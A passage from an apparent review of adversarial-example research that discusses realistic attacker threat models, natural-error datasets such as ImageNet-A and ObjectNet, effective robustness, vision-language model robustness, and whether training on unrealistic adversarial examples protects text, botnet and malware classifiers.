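### Which attackers have to make small changes

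Gilmer and colleagues take attackers seriously but doubt that real attackers are limited to small changes. In well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face such a limit, and sorted their examples by what the attacker can submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
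|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can notice | no compelling example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | a pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | a disguised face that has to get past a camera and guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | spam or working malware |
| Anything at all | an input that unlocks a stolen phone by face recognition |

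People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind if the pirate crops the picture, and a spammer can design an image from scratch. A less noticeable change may help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but if it fails, the attacker can still try an obvious one.

They object to the stop-sign attack because knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. This argument about effort fits the later finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that phishers mostly use simple tricks.

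An attacker who can use any picture has a simple option, which is to submit unaltered ones until the model gets one wrong. If the error rate is 5%, this takes about 20 tries on average. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and point out that many defences against small changes make it easier by raising the error rate on ordinary images. It is of little use to an attacker who needs to get one particular picture past a filter, such as a compromising photograph of a particular person. A filter with a 5% error rate will probably catch the unaltered photograph, so this attacker has a reason to alter it.

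Gilmer and colleagues attacked the strongest MNIST defence of the time, by Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. Their attack could change the background by any amount but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The defended model got every digit wrong. A simpler attack that drew a line across the image in a random direction needed a median of six queries and no access to the model's internals. Nobody had trained the model for such changes, so these failures are unsurprising, but they are a fair objection to calling the model secure.

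### Replies to the security objection

In the paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about the test set attack. The others suggest that a model with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. He replies that volume is usually irrelevant and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. An attacker can use FGSM to produce a working adversarial example against most undefended models in a single step, even though its outputs have zero volume in the space of images.

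He recommends choosing a model based on how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, which counts all errors equally, a model trained with a defence called adversarial logit pairing was preferable to an undefended model only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. Such a defence can therefore justify some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs where attacks are rare but very damaging, provided that attackers use the kind of change it covers.

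An attacker who can edit an image file and only has to preserve its content can also make small changes, so a model that fails inside the norm ball fails against this attacker too. Failing the norm-ball test is therefore a real warning, although passing it is weak evidence of security, as the background attack shows. The warning is much weaker for a road camera or a malware detector, because the attacker can't set each pixel or feature independently.

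### Errors in unmodified photographs

When nobody is attacking a model, artificial errors matter only if they help predict or prevent natural ones. Natural errors are not hard to find. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected them from photographs that people had posted and labelled on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if the classifiers got any crop right or if either gave the correct label a probability above 15%. They then chose clear pictures from the rest by hand.

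The result, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 categories. The graduate students who helped to build it could label about 90% of them correctly, while a newly trained ResNet-50 labelled only 2.17% correctly. Classifiers labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) extends the approach to object detectors.

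ImageNet-A cannot be used to estimate how common such errors are, because it contains only photographs that the classifiers got wrong. The counts from an intermediate stage of its construction are more informative. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 (11%) remained after automatic filtering. That figure could overstate the error rate, because some of the remaining photographs were probably mislabelled or unclear. It could also understate the rate, because the filter discarded photographs that the classifier got wrong when shown whole but right in one crop. If the true rate was anywhere near 11%, a tester of that classifier could have found realistic errors without a search algorithm, by collecting more photographs and having people check them.

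Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, built a test set by controlling how photographs were taken, rather than by picking images that classifiers got wrong. They asked online workers to photograph household objects at home, with the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation chosen at random. After checks, they kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures. Six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, performed 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

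ObjectNet also shows that natural images can be unlikely in use. Every picture is a real photograph, but the objects were rotated at random, so upside-down chairs appear far more often than they would in most cameras' images. The drop in accuracy measures how much classifiers depend on usual angles and backgrounds, and it probably overstates how often they would fail in an ordinary home.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) offers another explanation, which is that the pictures often contain several objects, while the classifiers were trained on pictures of one. This may account for part of the drop. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) built a test set without using any model's failures to select the pictures, and still found a large gap between accuracy on this set and on ImageNet.

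### Whether robustness to artificial changes carries over

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether classifiers that withstand artificial changes also do better on new, unmodified photographs. The study ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The artificial changes included PGD attacks and 38 corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. The natural tests included ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, video frames and ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in much the same way as ImageNet's original one.

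Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so a higher score on new photographs may have nothing to do with robustness. Taori and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the original test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the new one. The function $\beta$ predicts $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from $\mathrm{acc}_1$, using the results of ordinary models.

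Suppose ordinary models that score 75% on the original test set score 63% on the new photographs, and those that score 60% score 47%. Adversarial training lowers one model's score on the original test set from 75% to 60%, and the model then scores 54% on the new photographs. Its effective robustness is 7 points, because ordinary models with the same original score get 47%. But the model would have scored 63% without adversarial training, so the training lowered its accuracy on the new photographs by 9 points. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and a useful defence has to improve both measures.

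Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to PGD attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and robustness to PGD attacks for less than 1%.

Correlations are likely to be low when there is little variation to predict, and even the best of the more accurate models had an effective robustness of only about 2 points on ImageNetV2. This small variation is stronger evidence than the correlations, because it means training methods that clearly helped against artificial changes hardly improved accuracy on new photographs beyond what ordinary models achieve.

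There were exceptions in one test, which took the worst frame from a short stretch of video, a natural counterpart to searching a norm ball. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But their average relative robustness was negative on both, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for models based on ResNet-50, so the ordinary versions still got more of these frames right.

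On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model gained on both measures, by 22.7 and 5.7 points. This is plausibly because adversarial training makes a model rely less on fine texture, which a painting changes. Whether such training helps in use therefore seems to depend on how the inputs change.

Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several kinds of natural test, but its benefits were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

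Results on ImageNet-A differed from those on the other natural tests. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Its pictures were evidently hard partly because they had been selected for fooling ResNet-50, so even natural errors become outdated when developers replace the model. In an experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%. The selection of pictures limits what one can conclude from this drop, since both scores are close to the 0.5% expected from guessing.

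Taori and colleagues compared models, not individual errors. Their results are good evidence against using a norm-ball score to choose the model that will make the fewest mistakes on new photographs. They are weaker evidence about whether an artificial error near one seed indicates natural errors near the same seed. Ford and colleagues studied something closer to that question, using random noise.

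### Newer vision-language models

Many newer image classifiers learn from pictures and captions on the web. CLIP, one of the best known, labels a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". ImageNet-A is still a standard test for such models, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses it as one of its natural distribution shifts.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks. These versions scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, far above ResNet-50's 2% but below ordinary CLIP. They scored 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, also below ordinary CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer model family trained with a different method and different data, did best in nearly all the classification tests.

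The fine-tuning results agree with the older evidence that resistance to small changes doesn't carry over to naturally difficult inputs and may reduce accuracy on them. The comparison is rough because it sets six fine-tuned models against three original CLIP models, and differences in size may explain part of the gap. All 22 models are openly available, so the results may not apply to the large commercial models of 2026.

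One of the study's three "natural" tests also uses generated images of scenes that would rarely appear in real photographs. Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find prompts that made an image generator produce misclassified animals, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. CLIP scored 38.25% on these images. This method is closer to a latent search than to collecting photographs.

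A better test would start from the setting where people use the model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, warns that accuracy may fall sharply on medical images, documents, screenshots and photographs with unusual lighting. It adds that benchmarks rarely vary the wording of prompts, so a model's score may not reflect how well it handles the way people phrase their questions.

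### Training on unrealistic examples

An unrealistic example could help prevent failures if training on it repairs a weakness that realistic attacks also exploit. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this in three domains. In each, they trained models on examples from an unrealistic attack that takes little compute, then tested them against a more realistic attack.

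For text, the low-compute attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells important words, for example changing "poorly" to "pKorly". The realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which substitute words. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the low-compute attack was PGD. The realistic one was FENCE, a gradient attack that changes related features together so that, for instance, packet counts and byte totals remain consistent. For Windows malware, the low-compute attack was again PGD. The realistic one was AIMED, which alters the program file itself and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

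The table shows the share of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly. In the last column, the text models were trained on TextFooler's examples but tested against PWWS, while each of the other models was trained and tested against the same attack.

| Task and realistic attack | Ordinary model | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
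| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that TextFooler's examples gave. For botnets, PGD worked as well as the realistic attack, though the paper's discussion gives 96% and 99.7% where its table gives 100%. For malware, PGD made almost no difference.

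Realistic-looking feature vectors did not help with malware either. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a feature-space attack that satisfied all the constraints they had identified, such as keeping the number of imported functions consistent. Models trained on its examples scored 75.7%, slightly below the ordinary model. Satisfying the known constraints evidently doesn't make an example resemble those a real attack produces.

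The text result depends on what counts as realistic, which is debatable. By the stricter standards of Morris and colleagues, TextFooler often changes the meaning of a text. DeepWordBug misspells words, which Gilmer and colleagues note is an old trick of spammers. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7% of TextFooler's, so misspellings are easier to catch automatically. Against a spam filter without such a checker, though, DeepWordBug may be the more realistic attack.

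The perfect botnet scores also call for some caution. FENCE follows gradients, so a model whose gradients have become useless can appear robust to it, as with the defences that AutoAttack exposed. The comparison includes no gradient-free attack to rule this out. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with. Its area under the ROC curve (the chance that it ranks a random botnet example above a random normal one) was only 63.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

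### Why the answer differed by domain

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by how closely the artificial examples resembled the realistic ones. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which the attacks moved an input. They also measured how far each attack moved the input, as a multiple of the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class.

| Domain | Cosine similarity | Distance moved, unrealistic against realistic | Protection |
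|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.90 against 0.84; 0.78 against 0.80 | partial |
| Botnets | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.12 against 0.49; 0.06 against 0.09; 0.13 against 0.54 | full |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 against 42.26 | almost none |

These measures separate malware from the other two domains, but they don't explain why botnet detectors were fully protected and text classifiers only partly. The directions were about equally similar in both, and the distances matched better for text. The high similarity for text may also mean little, because Dyrmishi and colleagues measured it in the classifier's last hidden layer. Any attack that flips a binary label has to move the input towards the other class in that layer, whichever words it changes.

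AIMED's average distance of 42.26 is also doubtful. The published table lists a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02. About 1,500 distances, none of them negative, can't have a mean that small and a standard deviation that large, so the two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme cases dominate AIMED's average, and the typical change it makes may be much smaller than 42.

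Whether the attacks exploit the same weakness explains the results better. In the botnet data that Dyrmishi and colleagues examined, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A model that learns not to rely on this feature resists both attacks, even though PGD's feature vectors could never come from real traffic. In the malware data, PGD made tiny changes to almost all of the 24,222 features, while AIMED mainly changed groups of features that describe imported functions. Training against PGD therefore did little to correct how the model handled AIMED's more concentrated changes.

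Results for text attacks fall in between. DeepWordBug's misspelled examples lay close together in the classifier's last layer, while TextFooler's word-substitution examples were more spread out. Misspellings therefore probably exposed only some of the weaknesses that word substitution can exploit.

The domains also differed in training and model type. The text models were trained in several rounds on fresh adversarial examples, the botnet models were trained on adversarial examples throughout, and the malware model was retrained once on a fixed set. The malware model was a random forest, which has no gradients, so PGD was run on a separate neural network to generate its examples. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and three domains are too few to separate their effects.

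### When an unrealistic example is worth its cost

The botnet result suggests running a small test before producing many artificial examples. A tester can collect a few dozen realistic failures, keep them out of training, train the model on artificial examples and check whether it now handles the realistic failures without losing ordinary accuracy. If it doesn't, more of the same examples are unlikely to help. Dyrmishi and colleagues saw no further benefit from four times as many text or malware examples, and they conclude that examples that bring no improvement on a small scale never will. A fourfold increase can't prove this, but their conclusion is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop.

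Using unrealistic examples can also save less time than it seems. AIMED took 22,650 times as long per example as PGD, but at 45 seconds each, it would need only about 19 hours to produce the 1,500 examples that raised accuracy to 95%. TextFooler took less than five times as long as DeepWordBug. Where no realistic attack exists, experts must build one, which takes more effort than running it, so unrealistic examples are most worth trying in that case.

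An artificial example is informative without such a check if an attacker can submit it unchanged, or if the fault doesn't depend on what the input shows, such as a computation that returns "not a number". It is also informative about accidental failures if the same kind of change occurs in use, so random noise is a reasonable test for a model that takes images from a grainy camera. Errors found by a search that stays on the data manifold are more promising than ordinary attack outputs because they behave like ordinary test errors.

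Counting artificial errors is a poor way to estimate a failure rate, because a search finds rare errors as readily as common ones. Feature vectors that no real program or network connection could produce are useful only if they expose a weakness that real inputs share. Repairing a model can also make it worse. Retraining on HDA's examples almost quadrupled the error rate on ordinary images of house numbers.

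The case for artificial examples also depends on how rare natural errors are. If a classifier fails on one photograph in ten, testing it on 200 labelled photographs will produce about 20 natural errors, and there is little reason to invent any. If it fails on one in a million, finding 20 takes about 20 million labelled photographs, and an artificial search may be the only practical way to find faults. But the tester then has almost no natural errors to help check whether the artificial ones are relevant.
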